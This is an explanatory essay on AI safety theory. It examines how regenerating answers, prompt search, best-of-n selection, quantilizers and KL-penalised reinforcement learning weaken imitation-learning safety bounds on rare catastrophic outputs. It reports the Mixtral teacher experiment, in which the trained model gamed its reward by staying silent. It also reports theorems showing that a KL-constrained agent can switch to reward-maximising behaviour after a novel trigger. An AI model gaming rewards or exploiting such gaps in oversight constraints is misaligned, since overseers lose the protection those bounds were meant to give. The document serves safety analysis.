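# How regenerated answers, prompt search and automatic retries weaken an imitator's safety guarantee

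## What an imitator's safety guarantee says about one answer

In imitation learning, a machine-learning system learns to act from examples of somebody else acting. Researchers call the people who supply the examples the demonstrator and the system the imitator. Engineers have used the method for helicopter flight, self-driving cars and video games. Large language models also start out as imitators. Pretraining, the first stage of building one, fits a network to a huge body of human writing until the network can continue a passage roughly as people would.

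Imitation interests people who work on AI safety because most humans hold back from most terrible things, so a faithful copy of them should too. With some care, this expectation can be made into a probabilistic guarantee that the imitator will rarely do what its demonstrator would rarely do. The guarantee covers one answer, drawn once. In practice, people regenerate answers until they like one, programs search for prompts that score better, and automated pipelines rerun a model until a test passes. The answer that gets used has then been selected from many, and a guarantee about a single draw may not hold for it. How badly the guarantee fails depends on how strong it was for a single draw, and even there it was weaker than "will rarely do what its demonstrator would rarely do" suggests.

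### The hope that restraint carries over

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) points out that no human has ever had total control over humanity, and very few people who got it would accept human extinction. An imitator that seized control and then let everyone die would be a terrible imitation on both counts and easy to tell apart from a person. Training pushes the system towards being hard to tell apart from one.

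Cohen and Hutter then rebut six arguments to the contrary, most of which involve a goal-directed subroutine that develops inside the imitator and takes over its output. One, from Krueger's forum post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, is that human decisions come from planning, so a system that copies them well has probably recovered something like the planner. The imitator would then contain an optimiser whose aims nobody chose. Another, from Yudkowsky, is that good prediction requires choosing where to direct attention, that a subroutine making those choices has the goal of predicting well, and that most goals are easier to achieve with the whole world's resources. Cohen and Hutter reply to Yudkowsky that the subroutine's choices have only ever affected the computation it sits in. The simplest model of their consequences therefore covers only that computation, and a subroutine with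 that model has no reason to try to affect anything outside it. This reply depends on which hypotheses are simpler, and no experiment supports it.

Both sides are arguing about how far the imitator's probabilities can differ from the demonstrator's on the events that matter. The argument from indistinguishability is much weaker for rare events than for habitual behaviour. An imitator that does something appalling once in 100,000 answers has about a 99% chance of getting through a test of a thousand answers without doing it.

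### Two ways of being close

Fix a prompt, and let E be an event: any set of answers one cares about, such as "the answer contains working instructions for a poison". Write H(E) for the probability that the demonstrator produces E, and Q(E) for the probability that one call to the imitator does. The total variation distance between the two is the largest gap between H(E) and Q(E) over every event one could name. This is the imitation error, δ, and it gives a guarantee straight away:

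Q(E) ≤ H(E) + δ

The other common measure is the KL divergence. KL(H‖Q) is the average of log(H(answer)/Q(answer)) over answers drawn from the demonstrator, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. KL(Q‖H) swaps H and Q, so it averages over the imitator's answers instead, and its value can be very different. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, gives δ ≤ √(KL/2) for either order.

Training a language model on human text reduces KL(H‖Q). For each word (strictly, each token) that a person wrote, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A proof in *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) shows that the average of that loss equals the entropy of the human text plus KL(H‖Q). Training can't change the entropy of the text, so lowering the loss lowers the divergence.

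KL(H‖Q) averages over what people do, so it heavily penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to something people often write, but barely penalizes it for sometimes writing what people never would. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal example in which the demonstrator never performs some act and the imitator performs it with probability ε/2. KL(H‖Q) is then below ε, which can be arbitrarily small, while KL(Q‖H) is infinite. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) found a sign of this asymmetry in OLMo 2, an open family of language models, by comparing models of several sizes before and after supervised fine-tuning. The entropy of each model's own output roughly matched its loss on the data. Since the loss is the human entropy plus the divergence, the model's output is more spread out than human text by about the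 divergence. Some of that extra spread must come from putting probability on answers people wouldn't give.

A much better guarantee would be a ratio:

Q(E) ≤ e^ε · H(E)

Here ε caps the log-ratio log(Q/H) for every answer, so the imitator never performs an act that the demonstrator never performs. A small average log-ratio doesn't guarantee this cap, even when the average is taken in the favourable direction, KL(Q‖H). If H(E) is one in a billion and Q(E) is one in 100,000, a ten-thousandfold rise, KL(Q‖H) can be as small as about 0.00008 nats. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) proves a ratio bound for ordinary KL if the log-ratio stays close to its average except with some small probability, which is then added to the bound. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) replaces the average with a maximum, which removes the additive term.

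Copyright researchers can use such bounds because they can compute the probability of any sentence under both of their models. For example, *Anchored Decoding* (2026) pairs a strong model with a "safe" one trained only on permissively licensed text, and keeps the combined output within a fixed divergence of the safe model for every prompt. Nobody can compute the probability that people would write a given sentence, so a bound relative to people has to come from training, which gives the additive kind.

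### One in a billion plus one in 100,000

Some invented numbers show what this means. Suppose the demonstrator would produce a certain catastrophic answer with probability one in a billion, so H(E) = 10⁻⁹, and suppose the imitation is extremely good, with δ = 10⁻⁵, one in 100,000. The additive bound on one answer is

Q(E) ≤ 0.000000001 + 0.00001 = 0.000010001

The imitation error makes up 99.99% of that bound. Over a hundred million separate calls, the demonstrator would be expected to produce the catastrophe 0.1 times, while the bound allows about a thousand. A ratio bound that let the probability double (ε ≈ 0.69) would allow 0.2. Finding safer demonstrators, with H(E) as low as one in a trillion, would therefore hardly improve the additive guarantee.

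The figure is an upper bound, and the true Q(E) may be far lower. δ is the largest gap over all events, including harmless ones such as using a semicolon, so the gap on this particular catastrophe could be tiny, but the bound doesn't rule out a gap as large as δ. Certifying δ = 10⁻⁵ with Pinsker's inequality requires KL(H‖Q) below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats. For an act the demonstrator almost never performs, though, Q(E) can exceed KL(H‖Q) only slightly, so 10⁻⁵ nats would be enough. The bound is additive either way.

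Imitators do make mistakes their demonstrators didn't. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that a base model that fits the distribution well will still generate errors, even if its training corpus contains none. For example, a stranger's birthday can't be inferred from any pattern, so a model that has seen the date only once can't tell it from plausible false ones. If 20% of the birthday facts in the corpus appear exactly once, the base model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. In the notation above, H(E) is zero for false birthdays and Q(E) is around a fifth. The result concerns arbitrary facts, so it doesn't carry over directly to dangerous acts, but it does show that an error as small as 10⁻⁵ is a generous assumption for at least some kinds of prompt.

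### An imitator that asks when unsure

A different imitator can get nearer to a ratio bound. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes one that never stops learning and is never reset, so an early mistake can change everything that follows. The learner keeps a list of candidate models of the demonstrator, each with a weight that rises when the model predicts the demonstrator's actions well. At every step it forms a set of leading candidates, admitting each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. A smaller α admits more candidates. For each possible action, the learner finds the lowest probability that any candidate in the set assigns to it, and takes the action with that probability. Where the candidates disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, the learner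 hands the decision to the demonstrator and updates the weights on what the demonstrator does.

In the toy example, a demonstrator recommends restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency, and the learner considers about half a million candidate models of her taste. At one point the leading candidates gave one recommendation probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44, and the learner used the lowest, 0.11. A client wanted something on roughly 12,000 of the 32,768 time steps. The learner asked the demonstrator for help about 487 times on average across 20 runs, and no client quit.

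Taking the minimum keeps rare actions rare as long as the true demonstrator is in the leading set, because the lowest probability in the set then can't be higher than hers. The total probability of any action, including the times the learner asks and she performs it herself, is at most (1 + θ) times her own, where θ is the probability of asking at that step. Since θ is at most 1, the total is at most double hers, so on a single decision the one-in-a-billion act has a probability of at most two in a billion.

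Over a long history the factors multiply, and thirty doublings exceed a billion. But θ shrinks as the learner gathers evidence, and the expected sum of θ³ over all time is provably finite. The learner might still keep asking in a strange, unlikely history, and the "Preserving Unlikeliness" theorem has to allow for this. The theorem puts an upper bound on the imitator's probability of causing an event within t steps, based on the probability that the event would have happened if the demonstrator had acted throughout. This bound goes to zero as the demonstrator's probability does.

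The bound on the imitator's probability of an event E approaches zero very slowly as H(E), the demonstrator's probability of E, shrinks. In the limit, it falls in inverse proportion to the cube of the logarithm of 1/H(E), so squaring the demonstrator's probability, say from one in a billion to one in a billion billion, lowers the bound by a factor of about eight. With two available actions, α = 0.1, a prior weight of 0.5 on the true demonstrator and thirty steps, the bound for a one-in-a-billion event is in the thousands, which is useless as a cap on a probability. It drops below 1 only when the demonstrator's probability is near 10⁻²⁰⁷. The theorem establishes that an imitator can keep unlikely events unlikely in a world without resets, but it doesn't supply a figure anyone could put in a safety case.

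The theorem also assumes realizability, meaning that the true demonstrator is among the candidates, though the paper acknowledges that in practice there will always be some mismatch between a person and any computational model of that person. The setting must be "fair", meaning that the environment and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator took it. A website that treats software agents differently from human visitors breaks that condition. The true demonstrator must stay in the leading set, which happens with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is her prior weight. So the guarantee again includes an additive term, α/w. With the values above it is 20%, and reducing it to one in 100,000 means setting α 100,000 times smaller than w, which weakens the bound on how often the learner asks. But this risk applies once over the learner's whole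 lifetime, whereas δ applies to every call.

Nobody has built a language model this way. The exact method is intractable. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues would like to use it as the base for further training, but they say that finding a workable approximation is an open question.

### Where the guarantee stops

These results have three limits for a user of a real model, the first being that the guarantee covers only one draw. For Q(E) ≤ H(E) + δ that means one call, and for the theorem on unlikely events it means one history. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that, however small the gap on each text, the total variation distance between a batch of machine texts and a batch of human ones approaches 1 exponentially fast as the batches grow. This makes machine text easier to detect, but it is a problem for anyone relying on δ, because a rule that draws n answers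 and keeps the one with the best score (best-of-n) can choose from the whole batch.

The guarantee is also an average over prompts. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses the simplest kind of imitation, in which the learner fits the demonstrator's recorded actions using the same logarithmic loss as language models. It measures the result on situations that arise in the same way as the recorded ones. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats language modelling as a special case, with a fixed distribution of prompts. If δ averages one in 100,000 over that distribution, the imitator could still behave nothing like the demonstrator on one prompt in 100,000. That hardly matters if prompts keep arriving as they did in training, but it matters a good deal if someone is searching for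 unusual ones.

No deployed language model has a certified δ. The training loss can't provide one, because it is the sum of the entropy of human writing and the model's divergence from that writing, and nobody knows the entropy to anything like five decimal places. Rohatgi and colleagues report that if the true demonstrator is in the model class, the squared Hellinger distance (a relative of total variation) between imitator and demonstrator is at most 2·log(M/p)/n, where M is the number of models in the class, n the number of demonstrations and p the chance that the bound fails. For an act the demonstrator almost never performs, the imitator's probability Q(E) is at most roughly that squared distance, so a bound of 10⁻⁵ takes about 200,000 × log(M/p) demonstrations. A network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each has a log M of around 11 billion on the crudest count, so the bound would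 take more than 10¹⁵ demonstrated answers. Real networks surely learn faster than this worst case, but nobody can say by how much with the certainty a guarantee needs.

The guarantee is weaker if the true demonstrator is outside the model class, as human writers presumably are. Rohatgi and colleagues show that in some such cases the class contains a good model, but next-token training settles on one whose error grows with the length of the text.

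Detectors of machine text can put a lower bound on δ. According to *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), total variation distance limits how well any detector can do, and a detector can score above 0.9 on the usual scale (where 0.5 is guessing) only if the distance is above 0.5. So a detector that really performs that well on whole texts shows that δ over whole texts is above 0.5. Most of that difference will be in style. The paper's estimates of the distance fell as models became more advanced, which is encouraging, but 0.5 is still far above 0.00001.

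All of this applies to pure imitators, but the chat models people use are not pure imitators. After pretraining, developers train them further by reinforcement learning, which makes the kinds of answers that earn high rewards more likely. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues describe the leading language models of 2024 as reinforcement learners that a KL penalty keeps close to an imitative base model, and they tested how much protection this closeness gives. They had a language model, Mixtral, play a teacher talking to a student, rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies, and capped the teacher's KL divergence from the base model at 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

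When allowed to diverge from the imitator by 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student reliably earned a middling reward. With a limit of 10 nats, it did this some of the time. According to the paper, e¹⁰ is about 22,000, and it is doubtful that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training text has a teacher answering "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence. If that is right, the trained model stayed within its limit relative to the imitator but moved further than that from the people the imitator had copied. Even if somebody had a δ for the base model, it would not describe the assistant produced by the second stage of training. Most experiments on regenerating, searching and retrying use models that have been through this second stage, so they are evidence about how selection works but can't confirm or refute a pure imitator's guarantee.

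## What choosing one of n answers does to the guarantee

Best-of-n is the easiest kind of selection to analyse. A program independently draws n answers to one prompt, a selector scores them, and the user sees only the answer with the highest score. The selector is often a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, but it can also be a test suite or a person reading drafts. Developers use best-of-n to get better answers from a finished model, and Meta used it to produce training examples for its Llama 2 models.

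### How likely each answer becomes

For a fixed prompt, suppose for simplicity that no two possible answers get the same score. For an answer y, let F be the probability that a single call gives an answer scoring no higher than y, and let F⁻ be the probability that it gives one scoring strictly lower. Then F − F⁻ is Q(y), the probability that a single call gives y.

After n draws, the winner scores no higher than y only if all n answers do, which has probability Fⁿ. It scores strictly lower than y only if all n answers do, which has probability (F⁻)ⁿ. Subtracting leaves the probability that the winner is y itself:

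Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves this formula and gives the example of a model with three possible answers, which have probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 from the lowest-scoring to the highest. With n = 2, the formula changes these to 0.09, 0.72 and 0.19. With n = 10, the worst answer has a probability of about six in a million, the middle one 0.35 and the best one 0.65.

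Ten draws made the best answer 6.5 times as likely as in a single call, and could not have made it more than ten times as likely. The probability of choosing y is Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ, which equals (F − F⁻) times the sum Fⁿ⁻¹ + Fⁿ⁻²·F⁻ + … + (F⁻)ⁿ⁻¹. F − F⁻ is Q(y), and each of the n terms in the sum is at most 1 because F and F⁻ are probabilities, so the probability of choosing y is at most n·Q(y).

A simpler argument gives the same limit for any event E. The delivered answer can belong to E only if at least one of the n draws did, and the probability of that is at most n·Q(E). This argument ignores how the selector works, so it covers ties, a reader's whims and a selector that somebody designed to do harm. It doesn't need independent draws either, as long as each draw, taken alone, has the same distribution as a single call. It does need n to be fixed in advance. Combined with the per-call guarantee,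 Q(E) ≤ H(E) + δ, it gives

probability that the delivered answer is in E ≤ n(H(E) + δ)

In the running example, H(E) is one in a billion and δ is one in 100,000. With n = 100 the bound is

100 × (0.000000001 + 0.00001) = 0.0010001

or about one in a thousand. The demonstrator accounts for one ten-millionth and the imitation error for all the rest. Over a hundred million delivered answers, each the best of a hundred, the bound allows about 100,000 catastrophes, while a person answering each prompt once would be expected to cause 0.1. The ratio guarantee that let the demonstrator's probability double allowed 0.2 over a hundred million single calls, and it would now allow 20.

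The imitator's own probability would have to fall to one in ten million to bring the selected answer's probability back down to one in 100,000. Under the sample-size bound of Rohatgi and colleagues, that takes a hundred times as many demonstrations.

Selection can raise the probability of catastrophe by almost the full factor of 100. If a selector scored every catastrophic answer above every other answer, the probability after selection would be 1 − (1 − 0.000010001)¹⁰⁰, which is 0.0009996. A selector that scored them all at the bottom would return a catastrophic answer only if all hundred draws were catastrophic. Between these extremes, the effect of selection changes quickly with rank. When n is 100 and each answer is individually improbable, an answer at the 99th percentile of scores becomes 37 times as likely, one at about the 95.5th is unaffected, and one at the 90th becomes about 340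 times less likely. Where real scorers rank harmful answers has to be measured, and some do reward them.

### The same shift in nats

For best-of-n, KL(selected‖single call) is the average, over delivered answers, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under selection divided by its probability in a single call. Selection can multiply an answer's probability by at most n, so the KL divergence is at most log n, which is 4.6 nats for n = 100.

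The mean is in fact lower, because winners don't all come from the very top. Suppose that there are so many possible answers, each so improbable, that rank runs almost continuously from 0 to 1. An answer at rank u then becomes n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. For the highest-ranked of n draws, the average of log u is −1/n, so the average log-ratio is

log n − (n−1)/n

which is about 1.4 nats for n = 10, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

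Several earlier papers stated this expression as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n, but Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound. An answer with a sizeable probability takes up a block of ranks, and selection changes the probability of the whole block at once. Averaging the ratio across the block before taking the logarithm can only lower the result.

Their counterexample has two equally likely outcomes, scored 0 and 1. The best of n draws scores 0 only if every draw scores 0, which has probability 1/2ⁿ, so the probability of selecting the better outcome approaches 1 as n grows. The KL divergence of the selected distribution from the distribution of a single draw never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats. The old expression gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and grows without limit.

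The expression is accurate when the model is unlikely to give the same answer twice in n draws. An earlier derivation by Hilton and Gao relied on this condition without stating it. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the error at n = 100 is at most 0.02 nats. The condition usually holds for long, open-ended answers, but it fails for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", where Beirami and colleagues found the expression loose even at n ≈ 20 with a version of Google's Gemma model.

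They also show that the best of n answers beats a fresh single answer, by the selector's own scoring, at most n/(n+1) of the time. This is because the fresh answer is as likely as any of the other n to be the best, so it is the best once in n + 1 times. Going from 10 draws to 100 raises the maximum win rate only from about 91% to 99%, but it raises the cap on how much likelier a catastrophe can become tenfold.

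### What a few nats permit

Beirami and colleagues suggest that their result may help risk-management teams show that a deployed model has not drifted too far from a safe reference model. But a small KL divergence is much weaker evidence than the n-fold limit when the concern is rare catastrophes.

Suppose a team knew only that a new distribution was within 3.6 nats of the single-call distribution Q, and not that best-of-100 had produced it. The new distribution could put probability p on the catastrophe E and otherwise behave exactly like a single call. Its KL divergence from Q would be p·log(p/Q(E)) + (1−p)·log((1−p)/(1−Q(E))). If Q(E) is one in 100,000, this stays within 3.6 nats for any p up to about 37%.

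| n | KL from a single call, at most | Bound on the catastrophe from the n-fold limit | Bound if only the KL figure were known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 nats | 1 in 10,000 | 16% |
| 100 | 3.6 nats | 1 in 1,000 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats | 1 in 100 | 57% |

An average can also hide a large increase in the probability of a rare answer. In another example from Beirami and colleagues, a model has five possible answers, and the one with the highest score has probability one in 10,000. Choosing the best of 100 samples makes that answer about 100 times as likely. The KL divergence is then about 1.4 nats, of which the rare answer contributes less than 0.05. Almost all the rest comes from the way selection shifts probability among the four common answers.

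So best-of-n is safer than you would conclude from its KL divergence alone, because it also caps every probability ratio. Reinforcement learning that keeps a model within 3.6 nats of the imitator doesn't guarantee such a cap.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a decision rule with such a cap built in. Her quantilizer ranks possible actions by expected utility and then picks at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution, such as the distribution of what a person might do. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that a quantilizer sampling from the top 10% has at most 10 times the expected harm of the trusted distribution, and one sampling from the top 1% has at most 100 times. Harm here means any damage that the utility function leaves out. The bound holds because keeping only the top fraction q multiplies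 the probability of each remaining action by at most 1/q.

A quantilizer with q = 1/100 and the best of 100 therefore share the same cap. The quantilizer makes every answer in the top 1% a hundred times as likely and never picks any other. Best-of-100 gets close to a factor of 100 only at the very top, and about 37% of its winners come from outside the top 1%. Its average winner is at the 99.0th percentile, against 99.5 for the quantilizer. Taylor proved that no rule with the same cap can do better than a quantilizer on expected utility. However, the quantilizer has a larger KL divergence, 4.6 nats against at most 3.6 for best-of-100.

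Taylor's theorem assumes the quantilizer samples from the trusted distribution itself. MIRI's example is a system asked to cure cancer, which might find that giving people some other terminal illness also lowers cancer rates. If the trusted distribution assigns that plan a very low probability, the quantilizer is unlikely to choose it. But an imitator of the trusted person could assign the plan a probability up to δ higher than the person would, and quantilizing can multiply that error by up to 1/q. The bound becomes (H(E) + δ)/q, the same as for best-of-n.

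MIRI mentions two further weaknesses of quantilizers. They behave poorly in repeated games, because a rule that can make each of two choices 100 times as likely can make a particular pair of choices 10,000 times as likely. They also behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

*When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) shows that if people's own actions carry an average hidden loss of k, a quantilizer guarantees its average visible score minus k/q. Lowering q raises both the score and the penalty, and for many scoring functions the best guarantee comes from q = 1, which is plain imitation. Carey also considers a hidden component that could be arbitrarily good or arbitrarily bad, which he thinks is the right model for a fully general autonomous system. In that setting, only plain imitation keeps any lower bound, because a quantilizer could throw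 away the hidden benefits that had been offsetting the hidden harms.

The same trade-off gives a rough way to choose n. Suppose an answer's usefulness rises in proportion to its rank, from 0 for the worst answer to B for the best, and that a catastrophe does 1,000B of harm. The selected answer is worth B·n/(n+1) on average, and with the running numbers the expected harm is at most about 0.01nB. Plain sampling then guarantees an average net value of 0.49B, and best-of-9 guarantees 0.81B. Best-of-100 guarantees slightly less than zero, because the bound on the expected harm exceeds the average value of the answer. If a catastrophe does more than about 17,000B of harm, plain sampling gives the best guarantee. The linear scale of usefulness is an assumption, but any scale with a maximum gives the same pattern, because the benefit of more draws levels off while the bound on the harm keeps rising.

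### Why optimisers find behaviour the demonstrator never showed

A KL penalty limits the average log-ratio between the trained model's probabilities and the imitator's, but not the ratio for any individual answer. Cohen and colleagues prove that a model trained this way can behave very differently from the imitator even with a moderate KL budget.

Their first theorem is about an idealised imitator that considers every computable model of the demonstrator. Each model is a program with a starting weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. The weights then shift towards models that predict well. An agent maximises some reward while keeping its total KL divergence from this imitator, over its whole lifetime, within a fixed limit. The theorem concerns the moment when something first happens, which I will call the trigger.

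After any such trigger, the agent has a policy that earns nearly the maximum possible reward and has a limited KL divergence from the imitator. The limit depends on the length of the shortest program that can describe the reward function, the trigger and the reward target, plus a small constant, but not on how safely the demonstrator behaved.

The proof pairs each program that predicts the demonstrator with a slightly longer one that makes identical predictions until the trigger and predicts a reward-maximiser afterwards. The trigger has never happened before, so the two programs fit past data equally well. If the extra code is Δ bits long, the longer program has 2^−Δ times the weight of the shorter one. When the trigger comes, the imitator therefore gives the reward-maximising behaviour a probability of at least about 2^−Δ. Switching to that behaviour adds at most Δ × 0.69 nats to an agent's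 KL divergence from the imitator, and continuing it indefinitely adds nothing more.

More training data barely helps. The complexity of the simplest event that has never happened grows with the record, but Cohen and colleagues show that it grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the problem to that of self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

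Best-of-n is far less able to exploit this. Suppose Δ is only 30 bits, an assumption that favours the optimiser. A trained agent with a budget of 21 nats could adopt the reward-maximising behaviour every time. Best-of-100 would raise the behaviour's probability from about one in a billion to one in ten million, and making it likely would take around a billion draws. But the theorem also explains where some of δ comes from. A careful imitator has to give some probability to acts its demonstrator would never perform, because it hasn't seen enough to rule them out, and any kind of selection can make those acts more likely.

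The Mixtral experiment supports part of the argument. The teacher used up much of its KL budget in the first few replies, and staying silent afterwards added little divergence. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversation but kept the total budget the same, empty replies were about as frequent with a 10-nat budget and more frequent with a 20-nat budget, although the divergence per token had halved. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, rated the base model's transcripts better than the trained teacher's in 85% of comparisons at 10 nats and 89% at 20. The experiment did not test whether reward-maximising behaviour is generally simple, and Mixtral is not an explicitly Bayesian imitator.

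Limiting total variation distance instead would be worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that, even if the imitation is perfect, an optimiser under such a limit raises the probability only of actions that maximise its reward. It can put the entire permitted increase in probability on a single action.

One proposed remedy is to measure a policy's KL divergence from a more cautious imitator, which asks the demonstrator when it is unsure. As long as the true demonstrator is among this imitator's leading candidates, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than she does. Any policy within b nats of the imitator is therefore also within b nats of her, which is not true of an ordinary imitator.

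The same inequality gives a tighter bound for best-of-n. Counting the times when the demonstrator steps in, each draw has at most twice her probability of the catastrophe, so the best of 100 has at most 200 times her probability. In the running example, that is one in five million instead of one in a thousand. Drawing more answers doesn't multiply the one-off risk that she drops out of the leading set.

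When the candidates disagree completely, the cautious imitator gives every action zero probability, so no policy is close to it and the agent has to stop or ask for help. Cohen and colleagues think an ensemble of models might approximate the method, but they are reluctant to endorse using one where catastrophes are possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

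### A person who answers once, or a person with n drafts

The factor n comes from comparing the imitator's selected answer with a person's single answer. This comparison is natural when best-of-100 replaces one request to one person. But a company that runs a design competition already collects a hundred human drafts and keeps one, so the natural comparison there is with a person who writes n independent drafts, from which the same selector picks one.

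When one of n answers is selected, a perfect imitator can be up to n times as likely to cause a catastrophe as a person who answers once, but it is exactly as likely as a person who writes n drafts and has one selected in the same way. An imperfect imitator differs from the person with n drafts only through its imitation error. KL divergence adds up over independent draws, so the divergence between n human answers and n imitator answers is n times the per-call divergence. Passing both batches through the same selector can't increase it, so the KL divergence between the selected human answer and the selected imitator answer is at most n·KL(H‖Q), and the same is true with H and Q swapped.

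A per-call KL(H‖Q) of 10⁻⁵ nats keeps the imitator's probability of an act people almost never perform to about one in 100,000. With best-of-100 selection, the imitator's output distribution is within 0.001 nats of that of a human whose answers are selected the same way. But selection alone can move the human's distribution as much as 3.6 nats from that of a human who answers once.

The choice of comparison makes almost no difference for the catastrophe. The person with a hundred drafts delivers it with a probability of at most one in ten million. The selected imitator's probability can be about one in a thousand higher, because a divergence of 0.001 nats allows a rare act with that probability. For common events, the possible gap grows more slowly with n. Pinsker's inequality caps it at √(n·KL/2), so going from one draw to a hundred raises the cap tenfold, from 0.22 to 2.2 percentage points.

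KL divergences can't simply be added, so the 0.001 nats and the 3.6 don't show that the selected imitator is within about 3.6 nats of the person who answers once. A tiny KL(H‖Q) is compatible with an infinite KL(Q‖H). The bound n(H(E) + δ) is valid because ratio limits and total variation distances can be chained.

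## Whether selection favours harmful answers or screens them out

The n-fold limit is a worst case. Most real selectors aren't built to find harmful answers, and many penalize harm, so best-of-n may leave a catastrophe no more likely than before or make it much less likely.

### The amplification factor

The amplification factor of an event E is its probability after selection divided by Q(E), its probability in a single call. Suppose that scores vary so finely that ties never happen, and let F be an answer's rank, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. The winner's rank has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, as the proofs in *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) show, so selection multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by that amount. Averaging that multiplier over the answers in E gives

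amplification factor = n · 𝔼[Fⁿ⁻¹ | E]

where 𝔼 stands for an average, here over the single-call answers that belong to E. Since Fⁿ⁻¹ lies between 0 and 1, the factor lies between 0 and n.

If harm is unrelated to the score, the ranks of harmful answers are spread evenly from 0 to 1, like those of other answers. The average of Fⁿ⁻¹ is then 1/n, and the factor is 1 however large n is. For example, choosing the best-written of a hundred drafts does not make a catastrophe more likely if catastrophic drafts are as well written as the rest.

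If harmful answers always score in the bottom half, the factor is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, which is 1/512 at n = 10 and practically zero at n = 100.

If harmful answers are spread evenly over the top tenth of scores, best-of-n selection multiplies their probability by 10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), which is 6.5 at n = 10 and 9.9997 at n = 100. The factor never exceeds 10, because a single call lands in the top tenth one time in ten and selection can at most raise that to every time. In the running example, where Q(E) is about one in 100,000, best-of-100 would deliver the catastrophe in about one in 10,000 answers, compared with one in 1,000 at the n-fold limit.

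Real harmful answers are likely to be a mixture of some that score low and some that score high, so selection can reduce harm at small n and increase it at large n. Suppose 99% of harmful answers score in the bottom half and the other 1% are spread over the top thousandth of scores. At n = 10, selection multiplies the chance of a harmful answer by about 0.1, so anyone testing the system at that setting would conclude that selection removes nine harmful answers in ten. The factor rises to about 0.95 at n = 100 and 6.3 at n = 1,000.

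### Estimating the factor from logs

A log of single-call answers to one prompt is enough to estimate the amplification factor, without running best-of-n, if each answer has a score and is marked as harmful or not. When the M logged answers are sorted from lowest score to highest, the answer in position i wins a batch of n if the other n − 1 answers all come from the i − 1 below it. Its weight is the fraction of batches it wins, C(i−1, n−1) / C(M, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) gives these weights and handles ties by sharing the weight equally within each tied block. The total weight of the harmful answers estimates how often best-of-n would return one, and dividing that total by their share of the log gives the amplification factor.

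With ten logged answers and n = 3, there are 120 possible batches. If the one harmful answer has the second-highest score, it is selected in 28 of them, or 23%. It makes up 10% of the log, so selection multiplies its frequency by 2.3. If it ranked first, it would be selected in 36 batches and the factor would reach its limit of 3. If it ranked sixth, it would be selected in 6 batches and the factor would be 0.5. In the bottom two positions, it would never be selected.

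The method goes back to *WebGPT* (2021), a paper on a question-answering system that browsed the web. Its appendix used the method to predict how much people would like the best of n answers. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses it to estimate quality at every n from one pool of answers. The same weights can be used to estimate how often the selected answer is harmful. With many prompts, the overall factor is the average probability of harm after selection divided by the average probability of harm in a single call. Averaging the separate factors for each prompt would give too much weight to prompts where harm hardly ever occurs.

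The harm labels must not come from the selector's own scores. *WebGPT* chose answers with one reward model and judged them with another, trained on a separate part of the data. The second model predicted human preference well up to n = 64, but according to the appendix it would overestimate for large enough n, because it too would be over-optimised. Random noise in the scores also causes overestimates. If a hundred answers are equally good and a judge's scores vary around the truth with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score will average about 2.5 above the truth. Shah and Li show that giving the winner one fresh score removes this bias. Without a fresh score, each answer needs more scores than the selector uses, so that some are left for evaluation. Shah and Li's experiments use only synthetic scores.

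None of this helps much with very rare events. If the catastrophe has a probability of one in 100,000, a log of 8,192 answers to the prompt has a 92% chance of containing no example. From a log of that size with no examples, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that Q(E) is below about one in 2,700, and multiplying by 100 gives a bound of 3.7% for best-of-100. A few examples don't give a reliable estimate either, because at n = 100 the estimate depends almost entirely on the top few percent of scores. Suppose the log contains five harmful answers, four of them with low scores. If the fifth is at the 99.5th percentile, the estimated factor is 12, but if it is at the 95th, the estimate is 0.12.

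The factor depends only on how harmful answers rank, not on how common they are, so one way round this is to collect harmful answers deliberately. A team could gather 300 by provoking the model or writing them by hand, and score them against a large sample of ordinary answers. If none of the 300 ranked above the 95th percentile, then with 95% confidence at most about 1% of harmful answers collected this way do. At n = 100, the answers below that percentile contribute at most 0.6 to the factor and the remaining 1% contribute at most 1, so the factor is at most about 1.6, compared with a worst case of 100. At n = 1,000, the bound from the same data rises to about 10. These bounds assume that the collected answers score like the ones the imitator would produce unprompted, which nobody can check if the imitator almost never produces them.

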